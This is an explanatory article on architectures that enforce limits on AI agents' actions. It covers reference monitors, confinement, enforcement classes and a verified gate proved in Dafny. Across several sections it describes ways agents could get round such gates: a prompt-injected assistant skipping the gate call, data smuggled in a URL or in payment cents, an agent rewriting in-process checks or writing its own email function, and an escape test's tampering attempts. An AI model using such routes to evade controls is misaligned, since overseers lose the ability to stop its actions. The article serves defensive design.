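# How completely technical architectures can enforce limits on what AI systems do

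## How an AI system's effects pass through a gate

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that acts on the model's output, for instance by sending a message, paying a bill or running a program. The model produces only text, and the software finds the requests for action in that text and carries them out. Because the request and the action are separate steps, engineers can put a check between them, which can work regardless of why the model made the request.

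An *effect* is a change that an AI system makes outside itself, such as a payment, a sent email or a deleted file. A *channel* is any route by which the system can cause an effect. A *policy* is the rule for which effects, or sequences of effects, the system may cause. A *gate* is a component that checks a proposed action and can block it before it takes effect. Some architectures built from these parts stop every violation of a stated policy, some stop most, and some only keep a record. The ideas behind them date largely from 1972 to 1975, when computer scientists were trying to let people who did not trust one another share a single machine.

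A small example makes the parts concrete. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that acts for a user through tools such as `send_email`, which takes a recipient and a body, and `transfer`, which takes a recipient and an amount. The assistant works under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient never add up to more than a fixed cap in a day.
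- After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

### From the model's output to the outside world

Suppose the user asks this assistant to email a landlord about a moving date. The application, which is the program a developer has written around the model, passes the request to the model along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for the arguments it accepts. The model responds with a structured block that names `send_email` and fills in the recipient and the body. No email has been sent yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application extracts the arguments, runs its own code for that tool and returns the result to the model, which then either requests another tool or finishes.

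OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for its models, describes the same loop. Its sample code for `send_email` prints the recipient and body on the screen and returns the status "sent" without sending an email. If a developer replaces those lines with code that contacts a mail server, the same model output results in a real email. The effect therefore depends on the code that handles the call, so a limit on effects has to be enforced in that code.

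Many deployments put a tool server between the application and outside services such as a mail provider or a bank. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, the application sends a `tools/call` request to the tool server, which then contacts the outside service. A gate could sit in the application, in the tool server or on the connection between them. The protocol's draft specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but it only recommends that applications ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, so an application can comply without including a confirmation step.

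*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable definition of when a request becomes an effect. Its system runs an agent inside a small virtual machine and watches everything that crosses the machine's boundary. An outgoing event is an effect if its release makes it observable from outside, and it becomes irreversible at the moment of release. By this definition, a network request that leaves the virtual machine is an effect, but a scratch file inside it is not. Permission is not an effect either. In the system described in *Agenra* (2026), which checks tool calls against installed rules, a tool may fail after the monitor has approved the call. The monitor still counts the attempt against the agent's quota because it may never receive the outcome.

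A gate must act before that moment of release. In Ray's formal version, the gate receives the history of effects so far, the proposed action and any scores from classifiers that judge the action. It then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. Anthropic offers versions of web search, page fetching and code execution that run on its own servers, and these calls have usually finished before the application receives the response. A gate inside the application would then be too late to block them, so any gate for these tools has to run on Anthropic's side.

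### What training and text filters do instead

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This changes how often a model makes a bad tool call, but does not limit what happens after it makes one. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) states that training can make an agent more likely to keep to an agreement but cannot guarantee that it will.

Measurements show that a model's refusals in chat are a poor guide to its tool calls. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) matched harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe tool call ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's share was low because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests,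 but it made an unsafe call every time it did.

The exact numbers warrant caution because the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the prompts for the tool setting named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the tools. But *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same split within single interactions with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a stronger commercial model. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases where it refused the request in text.

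Instructions can reduce the problem considerably. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, adding safety reminders cut the rate for Gemma 3 27B from 25% to 3%. But a rate that depends so heavily on the wording of a prompt can rise again if the wording changes.

Text filters have a different weakness. They check what a model writes, but the same information can leave by a route they don't cover. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a filter checks outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent queries a database, encodes the answer in a web address and passes the address to its browsing tool, so the data leaves without going through the filter. McCann, who writes from a company called Mashin, distinguishes governing a model's outputs from governing its effects and regards both as necessary.

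A gate on effects does not catch harm that an agent does through its response text alone, and Hempel and colleagues exclude such harm from their scope. For example, a gate on `send_email` and `transfer` would not stop an assistant from giving its user terrible financial advice.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer. Its existing defences targeted outsiders, but the panel it convened worried more about a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to take control of the operating system. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what that user may do. Anderson pictured the list as a table, with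 a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might reach, and privileges such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

For the email assistant, the agent takes the place of the untrusted program, and the mail service and bank take the place of the files. The table needs some extension because whether `transfer` is allowed depends on the amount and on earlier transfers. A gate for an agent therefore has to check a call's arguments and the calls that came before it, as well as the name of the tool.

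Anderson attached three requirements to any mechanism that implements the idea:

- **It must be tamper-proof.** If a program can alter the mechanism, the check is worth nothing.
- **It must always be invoked.** If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security apparatus, and they have to satisfy the other two requirements themselves.
- **It must be small enough to verify.** Analysts have to be able to establish that the mechanism works correctly in all cases, or they have no basis for certifying the system.

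The last requirement rules out trusting a system just because hired experts failed to break into it. Anderson thought such "tiger teams" provided weak evidence of security. They can reveal flaws, but if they fail to break in, the system's security is still unknown.

Anderson then applied the requirements to a commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check did not meet the requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked. Programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the check suspended. If the operating system itself was treated as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. It also failed to resist tampering, since testers had already broken into the system several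 times.

Designers of agent systems now cite the same requirements, which remain hard to meet. Hempel and colleagues place their monitor on the host computer, outside the virtual machine, and treat everything inside as untrusted, including the model and any script it writes. Their *trusted base*, the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. They assume that these components are correct, that the monitored channels are the only ones to the outside, and that the company supplying the model does not collude with an attacker.

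*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a gate that checks every tool call without using a language model. By the paper's own account, the gate is only partly tamper-proof. The part small enough to verify is a pattern matcher for the surface form of a command, and an adversary can find ways around it.

*Agenra* goes further towards verification by providing machine-checked proofs for the functions in its core. But the compiler and runtime must still be trusted, and the application must describe its tools and data sources correctly. If an attacker corrupts the address book, the monitor will approve an email to the wrong person even though it follows its rules correctly. Anderson's original concept of the reference monitor likewise assumed reliable user identification, physical security, protected communication lines and working hardware.

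### Complete mediation and least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from the field's experience. They called one of them, *complete mediation*, the primary underpinning of a protection system: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an AI agent, the principle requires every channel in scope to pass through the gate.

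Saltzer and Schroeder extended the principle beyond normal operation to start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when an engineer might be inclined to switch the checks off. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and caution about storing the results of checks. A gate runs faster if it looks up the assistant's permissions once and stores them, but if the user revokes access at noon, the stored permissions are wrong from then until they are updated.

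The principle of *least privilege* is that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. The email assistant doesn't need a tool for deleting files or a command line, so a careful developer gives it neither. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for the principle mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that it leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. For agents, it makes complete mediation easier. A command line can start almost any program, so it opens many channels at once. If the assistant has only two narrow tools, there are only two kinds of request to check, provided that nothing else in the surrounding software can reach the network.

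Under a third principle, *fail-safe defaults*, a system should refuse whatever it has no explicit reason to permit, because this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a developer leaves a legitimate recipient off an approved list, the user soon complains that an email was blocked. When the system instead relies on a forbidden list and the developer forgets a dangerous recipient, the email goes out and quite possibly nobody notices.

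Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and cautioned that focusing on mechanisms that are "logically impossible to defeat" may produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

### The confinement problem

Complete mediation requires knowing what the channels are. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) showed why that is difficult. In its hypothetical example, a customer runs somebody else's program, such as one that computes taxes, and gives it private data. The customer wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Constraining the program in this way is the *confinement problem*.

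The most obvious way for the program to leak data is to write it to a file that the owner can read, but there are subtler ways. If the owner receives a copy of the bill, the program can encode data in the amount charged. If the system prevents two programs from opening the same file at once, the program can send data one bit at a time by opening and closing a file while the owner's program keeps testing whether it is free. The program can also vary its load on the machine and let the owner measure the slowdown. Lampson sorted these routes into storage, *legitimate channels* such as the bill, and *covert channels*, which nobody intended for communication.

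The assistant's legitimate payments are a channel of this sort. Suppose an attacker controls a recipient whom the assistant may pay. If the assistant can choose the cents in each payment, every transfer can carry two decimal digits, so five small transfers can deliver a nine-digit identity number. The assistant sends no email, and each payment looks ordinary.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, under which the confined program may call no other program. This works, but the program can then do hardly anything useful. A milder rule lets it call other programs if each is either trusted or also confined. Lampson proposed that the customer determine what goes into legitimate and covert channels, for example by computing the bill from published prices, and that the operating system enforce the result. That may require deliberately slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk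 activity to hide the real pattern. Since this can be inefficient, Lampson also suggested merely limiting how much information leaks. In the payments example, a gate that accepted only whole-euro amounts would remove the two free digits, though the number of euros and the timing of each transfer could still carry information.

Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. This makes the words "in scope" important in the definition of complete mediation. A designer can show that every listed channel passes through the gate, but usually has to assume that the list is complete.

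Hempel and colleagues define "confinement" more narrowly than Lampson did. In their system, it means that every effect passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes observable outside. Their definition does not cover covert channels or escapes from the virtual machine. With those exclusions, the guarantee holds even for a fully hostile agent.

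Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement from *authorization*, the decision about which effects to release. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the assistant reads, and the assistant may then make a payment for the attacker using permissions it legitimately holds. Every such payment still goes through the monitor, so confinement holds. Whether the monitor stops the payment depends on the policy and, where the policy does not settle the matter, on a judge, which in their system is by default another language model. They derive confinement from their stated assumptions, but they do not guarantee authorization, which they test by experiment.

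## Proposed classes of enforcement and the criteria that separate them

A system can have a gate and still let forbidden actions through. The agent may reach the outside world by a route the gate does not cover, the gate may misjudge an action, or it may respond too late. Several researchers and vendors have therefore proposed grades of enforcement, most of which fit into three classes:

- Under *strong enforcement*, a gate that the system can neither avoid nor alter refuses every violation of a stated policy before it takes effect, under stated assumptions.
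- Under *partial enforcement*, the architecture stops some violations in time, but others can pass through a missed channel, a wrong judgement or a late check.
- Under *detection only*, a log or an alert may reveal a violation, but nothing in the architecture stops it.

Each proposal has its own terms, and the same word can mean different things in two of them. Nearly all the proposals date from 2026, and many come from people at companies that build controls for agents.

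### Four published scales

The simplest scale comes from *Three tiers of enforcement for AI agents*, an undated blog post by Gomes Marques that promotes software from a company called Asqav. In the *strong* tier, the agent has no direct access to its tools. It sends each call to a proxy, a program that checks the call against the policy and forwards or refuses it. In the *bounded* tier, the agent asks a gate for approval before it acts and reports the outcome afterwards. It could skip the request, but the action would then lack the gate's signature, and an auditor could notice. In the *detectable* tier, the software signs a record of each action and links it to the previous record, so that later tampering shows. Gomes Marques recommends the strong tier for payments, deletions and database writes, the bounded tier for routine operations and the detectable tier for everything.

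*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft specification by Iman Schrock of EMILIA Protocol, Inc., has a similar but more formal scale. It concerns signed records showing that a named person approved an action, and its classes depend on which component checks the approval. In *Verified Execution* (labelled STRONG), the system of record, such as a bank's payment system, checks the approval and does not act without a valid one. Only someone who controls that system can bypass the check. In *Gated Middleware* (STANDARD), a layer between the agent and the credential needed for the action checks the approval. This protects well against agent errors and prompt injection, but an operator who controls the code can bypass it. In *Evidence Only* (BASIC), actions go ahead regardless of approval, and the records are used for audit.

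This is an Internet-Draft, a working document valid for at most six months, not an adopted standard. Schrock (2026), in *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts*, applies the same three classes to gates for high-risk actions and describes that profile as experimental and not independently audited.

A company may run agents on several platforms, and Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, points out that the same act looks different on each. Publishing a file may appear as a shell command on one platform, a tool call on another and a step in a hosted session on a third. A central control system can pause the action on some platforms, but on others it receives a report only afterwards. Since a record that merely reads "approved" hides this difference, Wang attaches one of four classes to each approval:

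- *Pre-execution gate*: the control system, or a component attached to it, can pause the action before it has side effects.
- *Delegated runtime control*: another component close to the agent enforced the decision, and the control system kept the record.
- *Runtime controlled*: the platform completed the action without a firm review beforehand.
- *Observe only*: the evidence arrived after the action, or after the agent had abandoned it, so the control system cannot claim to have been able to stop it.

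Wang tested whether these classes matter on a private benchmark of 96 cases, made by replaying 24 template actions on four kinds of platform. The system had to either allow each action, simulate it first, send it to a person or block it. The full system handled all 96 cases as expected. When Wang removed the class information, accuracy fell to 91.7% and the share of cases sent to a person rose from 29.2% to 37.5%. Both changes amount to eight cases, so all eight errors were actions wrongly sent to human review. The test shows that the classes help to direct scarce human attention, but not whether any of the gates would hold against an agent trying to get past them.

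*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes a simpler distinction, based on whether a policy engine evaluates an action before or after it runs. In *prospective* mode, the engine evaluates each proposed action before it runs and can prevent a violation. In *retrospective* mode, it receives logs afterwards and can only flag a violation. The paper describes the two modes as "strictly ordered by governance strength" and treats retrospective review as a fallback. Sometimes this is the only option, for example when a company uses an outside agent service that supplies logs but provides no way to intercept actions. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

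They also distinguish *voluntary* compliance, in which the agent calls the policy engine itself and may skip the call, from *enforced* compliance, in which no action can run without passing through the engine. In their view, only enforced compliance gives guarantees that anyone can verify.

### Where the scales disagree

Several of the published labels fall into more than one of the three classes (strong enforcement, partial enforcement and detection only), depending on facts that the label leaves out.

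| Scale | Strong enforcement | Partial enforcement | Detection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomes Marques | Strong, if the proxy is the only route to the tools | Bounded, if the agent usually calls the gate | Detectable; also bounded, if the agent skips the gate |
| *EP Authorization Receipts* | Verified Execution; also Gated Middleware, if the agent has no other route and the operator is trusted | Gated Middleware, if the claim also covers a hostile operator | Evidence Only |
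| Wang | Pre-execution gate or delegated runtime control, if the gate covers every channel and decides exactly | The same two classes, if the gate has gaps or makes errors | Observe only; also runtime controlled, if a record exists |
| Kaptein and colleagues | Enforced interception with an exact rule | Enforced interception with a risk threshold; voluntary compliance | Retrospective mode |

Gomes Marques puts the proxy in the top tier, but it fits Schrock's middle class, because Schrock also considers an operator who wants to defeat the gate. A proxy could refuse every forbidden call an agent makes and still be easy for an administrator to switch off. Whether it provides strong enforcement depends on whether the claim covers the administrator as well as the agent.

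The bounded tier is weaker than its name suggests because the gate works only when the agent calls it. The gate can refuse a transfer above the daily cap, but nothing stops the transfer if a malicious web page persuades the email assistant to skip the call. An auditor can then notice the missing signature only by checking another record of the transfer, such as a bank statement, because an agent that skipped the gate leaves the same signatures as an agent that did nothing.

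Alongside the four approval classes, Wang rates ways of attaching a control to a platform by how closely the control can follow and interrupt the agent's work. Code built into the agent's program is "strong", a gateway at the boundary of a service is "moderate", and an observer that receives results afterwards is "weak". Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, consider instead whether the agent can remove the control. They come close to reversing Wang's top two ratings, arguing that an agent with enough access to its own program can reach any control that runs there.

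Some proposals classify enforcement mechanisms without regard to where enforcement happens. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes a range from *hard* mechanisms, which are deterministic, to *soft* ones, which rely on machine learning and cannot guarantee success. It treats location as a separate dimension. A fixed rule that an agent can skip therefore counts as hard, though it gives little protection, while a language model that judges every action at a gate the agent cannot bypass counts as soft.

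*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides mechanisms into preventive, detective and corrective, and adds a structural category for measures such as sandboxes and network isolation. The paper presents this as a classification by timing, but a sandbox limits what the agent can reach throughout its run rather than acting at a particular moment.

*The Witnessed Execution Protocol (WEXP)* (Sergeev and Ikher, 2026) instead grades how strongly a record supports the claim that an action happened, on a scale from WL0 to WL5. A forbidden payment could have excellent evidence behind it even if no gate ever examined it. Sergeev and Ikher also list related schemes that use numbered trust levels or bronze, silver and gold tiers, and warn readers not to confuse them with their own.

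### The two main sources for the criteria

It is more useful to state the conditions behind a label than to argue over the label. Two works supply most of them. Dobrin and Chmiel, who work at a company called ARYA Labs, built a separate program that has to authorize every consequential action of an agent. They list four properties that such a control needs:

- **Process separation.** The control runs in a different process from the system it controls, which can use the control's interface but cannot change its code, settings or stored data.
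- **Enforcement before the action, on the only path.** Every consequential action passes through the control before it takes effect, and the deployment offers no other way to act.
- **Fail-closed behaviour.** If the control is missing, broken or unreachable, the action does not happen.
- **External signed evidence.** Every allowed action leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can verify, and the control itself does not hold one of the keys that sign the log.

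They consider each property necessary but none sufficient alone. They acknowledge that all four are old ideas in computer security and claim credit for applying them together to AI agents.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, offer a stricter and more abstract standard. By "physics" they mean rules about which changes of state a system can make, and they apply these rules to long-lived AI systems that use tools and can gain new ones. They call the gate a *membrane* and the record that ties a decision to an action a *witness*. A system is *strongly governable* only if it obeys these laws:

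- **Witness.** Every external effect has an explicit decision and a record bound to that decision.
- **Non-bypass.** Every external effect passes through the membrane.
- **Atomicity.** The decision, its record and the effect happen as one indivisible step, so the effect never exists without the record.
- **Replay.** A reviewer who has the record, the same version of the policy and the declared context can reconstruct the original decision.

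These laws are part of Romanchuk and Bondar's definition of a strongly governable system, so no experiment was needed to establish that a system that breaks the non-bypass law is not strongly governable. The laws are still useful for finding weak points in a design.

Together, the two works and the published scales yield six criteria.

### Refusal before the effect

Suppose the email assistant may send each recipient at most €500 a day, and it sends one of them €900. A monitor that notices a second later can alert the user, but the money has gone, so the monitor has detected the violation without enforcing the cap. *SARC* (2026), a framework for placing checks in agent systems, therefore requires that rules that must never be broken be checked before the action, if the information needed is available by then. It makes an exception for actions that unfold over time, which a monitor may abort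 partway through. Aborting stops only the remainder, because whatever has left the system has already taken effect.

Checking beforehand is still not enough if something can change between the check and the action. For example, the gate may approve a €50 payment to the landlord, but an attacker may replace the landlord's account number before the bank receives the request. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. In Schrock's remedy, each approval works only once and contains a fingerprint computed from the exact action, so it does not fit an altered one. The system must also check the approval and mark it as used in a single step. Otherwise, two copies of the same request arriving together could both pass. Schrock considers a list of used approvals kept only in working memory insufficient for a real deployment; a restart, for instance, would erase it.

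The atomicity law also requires the record to be part of that single step. Getting the order right is easy, since the gate can write the record, wait for confirmation and then release the payment. But making the whole sequence indivisible is hard when the log and the bank run on different companies' computers, because a crash can come between the two steps. If the record is written first, such a crash leaves an approval for a payment that never happened, which is a much less serious error than a payment with no approval on record.

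### No other route

Even a perfect gate cannot stop an agent that can go around it. Dobrin and Chmiel give two ways this can happen: the agent does not call the control, or it has a capability that the control does not cover. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that has a governed email tool but can also run code, so it writes its own function to send emails directly. They acknowledge that interception assumes the agent stays inside the governed environment, and they leave agents that modify themselves as an open problem. The gate in their example falls short of Saltzer and Schroeder's standard of complete mediation because it covers only one of the agent's two channels for sending email.

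A tool that rejects any request without a credential held only by the proxy is safer than one that relies on a secret address, because the agent cannot use the tool directly even if it learns the address. Gomes Marques argues that an agent in the strong tier cannot skip the proxy because it "does not know where the tool lives", but the address can turn up in an error message or a configuration file, or the agent may be able to guess it.

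The set of routes can also grow. Romanchuk and Bondar list eight types of channel:

- network access
- shared files
- running code
- money
- deploying software
- communication
- starting new processes
- making new connections

The paper acknowledges that any claim of completeness fails if the list of channels leaves one out. It also counts an increase in what the system can do as an external effect, even if nothing outside has changed yet. In its example, a system installs a payment connector and obtains a credential for deploying software, but uses neither. A monitor that looks only for payments and deployments would find nothing wrong, but the non-bypass law requires the installation itself to pass through the membrane.

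Under their test, any change to the system's permissions, tools, running components or connections counts as this kind of growth. The test is deliberately broad, so some harmless changes will also go through the gate.

They treat changes to the policy separately. Let *Reach_H* be the set of all sequences of channel uses, at most *H* steps long, that have some chance of happening under a permitted strategy. A policy change counts as an expansion if everything else stays the same and

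*Reach_H*(before) ⊊ *Reach_H*(after),

which means that every sequence possible before is still possible and at least one new sequence has become possible. Suppose the assistant's policy forbids any email after a payment, and someone removes that rule. With *H* = 2, the sequence "money, then communication" becomes reachable, and the change counts as an expansion even if the assistant never sends such an email. For real systems, Romanchuk and Bondar do not claim that anyone can generally compute this set exactly. A designer can more easily require approval for every policy change, whether or not it expands anything.

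### Separation from the controlled system

If the gate runs inside the agent's own process, an agent that can execute code may be able to rewrite it. A running Python program can replace one of its own modules, so the agent could replace the function that checks transfers with one that always returns "allowed". Calls would still pass through something that looks like the gate, so the second criterion would appear to be met even though nothing is being checked.

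Many products run checks inside the agent's process despite this risk. Dobrin and Chmiel describe Galileo Agent Control, an open-source system in which developers attach checks to the agent's own functions. A failed check raises an error inside the process before the action proceeds. The designers put the checks there so they could inspect every step the agent takes, including those that never cross the system's boundary. Such a check may cover more steps than one outside the process, but it may also be easier to remove. A designer could use both, with the inner check catching ordinary mistakes and an outer gate blocking the action if the inner check fails.

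Dobrin and Chmiel tested their own separation with a program built to escape. They ran it in a replica of a production system that could modify its own components. The program repeatedly tried to rewrite the safety-critical parts, including the gate. The gate blocked all 704 of these attempts and allowed 296 harmless changes. When the permitted level of autonomy was zero, it blocked another 300 changes of both kinds.

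The result supports the design but cannot prove that it is complete. The test covered only attack types its designers chose, under the assumption that the program could not read the operator's signing key. It checked the gate's decisions but not whether authorized changes took lasting effect. The architecture also does not protect against an operator who signs a malicious policy. Outsiders could detect such misuse later, but preventing it would require signatures from several people, a feature Dobrin and Chmiel plan but have not yet built.

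### Fail-closed behaviour

Every gate stops working at some point, and the design has to settle what happens then. If the assistant's software treats a missing answer as permission, an attacker need not defeat the gate's logic at all. Overloading it is enough. Schrock calls treating uncertainty as permission the most dangerous defect in a gate, and requires refusal in a long list of cases:

- the component that evaluates the policy is unreachable, returns an error or takes too long
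- the answer is not one of the recognized decisions
- the action differs from the one in the request
- a required field is missing or malformed
- the approval fails verification

Dobrin and Chmiel apply the same idea to the whole system. The agent does not start if the gate is unreachable, and it stops taking consequential actions if the gate disappears while it is running. They say one part of the mechanism shortens any unprotected period to the time the software needs to notice the outage, which suggests that some unprotected time may remain.

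For certain rules, the design also allows everything on that path when the list of patterns is empty. It restricts who can set such a list, but under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, an empty list would permit nothing.

Failing closed reduces availability, since an attacker who floods the gate can halt legitimate work. Schrock accepts this, and adds that actions for which availability matters more than safety should not be put behind such a gate. Operators may also leave a working gate open on purpose. Schrock's profile has a "warn" mode, in which the caller may ignore a refusal, and an "observe" mode, which records what the gate would have refused. Both are useful for trying out a new policy. In either mode, the system provides only detection, even if its architecture could support strong enforcement.

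### A policy the gate can decide

A gate can be unavoidable, tamper-proof and prompt, and still let a violation through because it fails to detect that the action is one. The €500 daily cap has an exact test, and the gate can have all the data it needs to apply that test before the money moves. The rule "never send a misleading email" has no exact test, so the gate can only estimate whether an email breaks it.

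*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives four conditions for a good runtime control. The event must be observable before it happens, the rule must be determinate enough to apply, the interruption must be tolerable in practice, and later review must come too late. Strong enforcement depends on the first two conditions, while the last two concern whether enforcement is worthwhile.

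A gate may be unable to enforce a rule even when it can observe the relevant events. Ray cites a classical result that gates that work by watching a system run can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules for which every violation can be identified at a definite point in a sequence of actions. "Never exceed the cap" is a safety property. "Eventually reply to every customer" is not, because an agent that has not yet replied might still do so.

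Kaptein and colleagues show how a gate can intercept every action and still provide only partial enforcement. In their framework, each rule returns a number from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the probability that the action violates it. Under an example rule about leaks, if the agent has read data with a sensitivity of 3 out of 5, any external message scores 0.6, whatever it contains. A gate that blocks only scores above 0.7 would let the data out, but lowering the threshold to 0.5 would also block a harmless note to a landlord.

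They combine several rules with the formula

*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the score from one rule. Two rules that return 0.6 and 0.5 give a combined score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The organization then sets a budget for the expected number of violations and tries to complete as much useful work as possible within it. This is a sensible way to manage risk, but a budget above zero permits some violations by design.

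They still require each rule to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same score. Otherwise the gate could allow an action once and refuse an identical one later, and an auditor could not check either decision. A deterministic rule can still be wrong. Schrock notes that a gate that gets its decisions from a separate policy component will allow a forbidden action if that component is misconfigured.

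### Evidence the system cannot alter

Evidence differs from the other criteria because a gate could refuse every forbidden transfer without recording anything. But without a record, nobody outside could tell that gate from one that an attacker had taken over and set to approve everything. Dobrin and Chmiel include signed evidence for this case. Anyone with the operator's public key can work out the correct decision from the policy and the request, then compare it with the one the gate signed. This reveals a compromised gate but does not undo the actions it has already allowed.

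The replay law has the same purpose, and it restricts what can serve as a gate. If a language model judges each action and its answers vary between runs, a reviewer may fail to reconstruct the decision even with identical inputs. Replay also reconstructs only the gate's decision, not the agent's reason for proposing the action.

The source of the evidence matters as much as the signature on it. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) separates *voluntary* statements, where the signature covers a fingerprint that the caller supplies, from *authoritative* ones, where the issuing platform works out the fingerprint from independent evidence. For a code change, the platform fetches the change again from the site that hosts the code. A valid signature on a voluntary statement shows that nobody has altered the statement since it was signed, but the agent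 may have supplied false information. Sergeev and Ikher's scale sets a similar limit, allowing a witness to claim only what it can establish from the boundary it controls or can independently verify.

### The criteria applied to the three classes

For strong enforcement, a system has to meet the first five criteria in the table for every channel in scope. If it misses one, some violations can get through, and the enforcement is partial at best.

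| Criterion | Strong enforcement | Partial enforcement | Detection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal before the effect | The gate refuses every violation in time | The gate refuses some violations in time | Nothing refuses the action; a response comes afterwards, if at all |
| No other route | Every channel in scope passes through the gate | Some channels lie outside the gate, or the agent can skip it | Actions need no permission, though a monitor misses those outside its view |
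| Separation from the controlled system | The system cannot change the gate or its policy | The gate may share a process with the agent, which could alter it | An agent that can alter the monitor can silence it |
| Fail-closed behaviour | A broken, unreachable or undecided gate means refusal | Some faults let actions through | Actions continue when the monitor fails |
| A policy the gate can decide | The gate has an exact rule and the facts it needs before the action | The gate may rely on a probability or a fallible judgement | Reviewers can use facts that emerge later, but cannot prevent the action |
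| Evidence the system cannot alter | Shows whether the gate was working; refusal does not depend on it | Helps to find violations that got through | Provides the only protection, by making violations visible |

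## Strong enforcement by a verified gate

Strong enforcement needs better evidence than testing because a gate that survives every attempted attack may still have flaws, as Anderson argued about tiger teams. A mathematical proof can sometimes provide that evidence, because a gate is ordinary software and the actions it receives have a known form, even if their number is unlimited. Proving that the gate works does not require predicting which action the model will choose.

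Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove a guarantee of this kind for an agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions. They rank safety guarantees by the range of situations each one covers:

- An *empirical* guarantee covers the inputs that somebody has tested.
- A *distributional* guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution.
- A *universal* guarantee covers every action that the interface can express.

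In this ranking, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring of a model's written reasoning give empirical guarantees. Training on human feedback gives a distributional guarantee at best. Sandboxes, which use the operating system to confine a program, also rank as empirical, because engineers audit them but do not prove them correct. Only a verified framework gives a universal guarantee.

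The ranking orders guarantees by how much behaviour they cover, not by how much the guaranteed property matters. A universal guarantee that an agent reads files from only one folder does not ensure that it will report their contents honestly. Sandboxes also rank low more because they lack a proof than because sandboxing is weak. Researchers have verified an operating system kernel, seL4, and a sandbox built on it could support a stronger claim.

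### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

Moon and Varshney use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each procedure must guarantee, and Dafny accepts the program only if it can prove those statements.

In their Dafny program, the AI model is a procedure with no body. The program specifies only that the procedure returns a value of type `Action`, which lists the available kinds of action and their arguments. Any proof about the rest of the program must therefore hold for every value of that type, whether it comes from a well-behaved model, a model under an attacker's control or a random number generator.

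An abstract model describes in simplified form how the gate responds to each action. A first proof shows that this model is safe for every sequence of actions. A second proof shows that the gate's program *refines* the model, meaning that every step the program can take matches a step the model allows.

### A case with two action types

A made-up assistant with two action types shows what these proofs involve. `Save(name, address)` stores an email address in its contacts, and `Send(name, text)` emails the text to the address stored under that name. The policy forbids emailing one address, X.

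The abstract model keeps only a set of saved addresses, which starts empty. `Save` adds the address to the set unless it is X. `Send` emails some address in the set or does nothing. The concrete program keeps a dictionary of names and addresses, does not store X, and looks up the name when it sends an email. The two correspond as long as every address in the dictionary is also in the set.

| Action | Proof that the abstract model is safe | Proof that the program refines it |
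|---|---|---|
| `Save(name, address)` | This action sends no email. If the address is X, the set stays as it was. Otherwise, the set gains an address that is not X. | The program stores an address only if the abstract model adds it, so every stored address is still in the set. |
| `Send(name, text)` | The email goes to a member of the set, and X is never a member. The set stays as it was. | The program emails an address from the dictionary, which is also in the set. If the name is unknown, it sends nothing. |

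Each entry has to hold for every possible name, address and text. At the start, the set and the dictionary are both empty, so they correspond and neither contains X. Since every action preserves both facts, no sequence of actions can send an email to X.

A reviewer might skip `Save` because it sends nothing, but `Send` is safe only because of the check in `Save`. If a programmer deletes that check, the proof for `Save` fails in the case where the address is X, and Dafny rejects the program. The proof therefore covers attacks that combine several harmless-looking steps.

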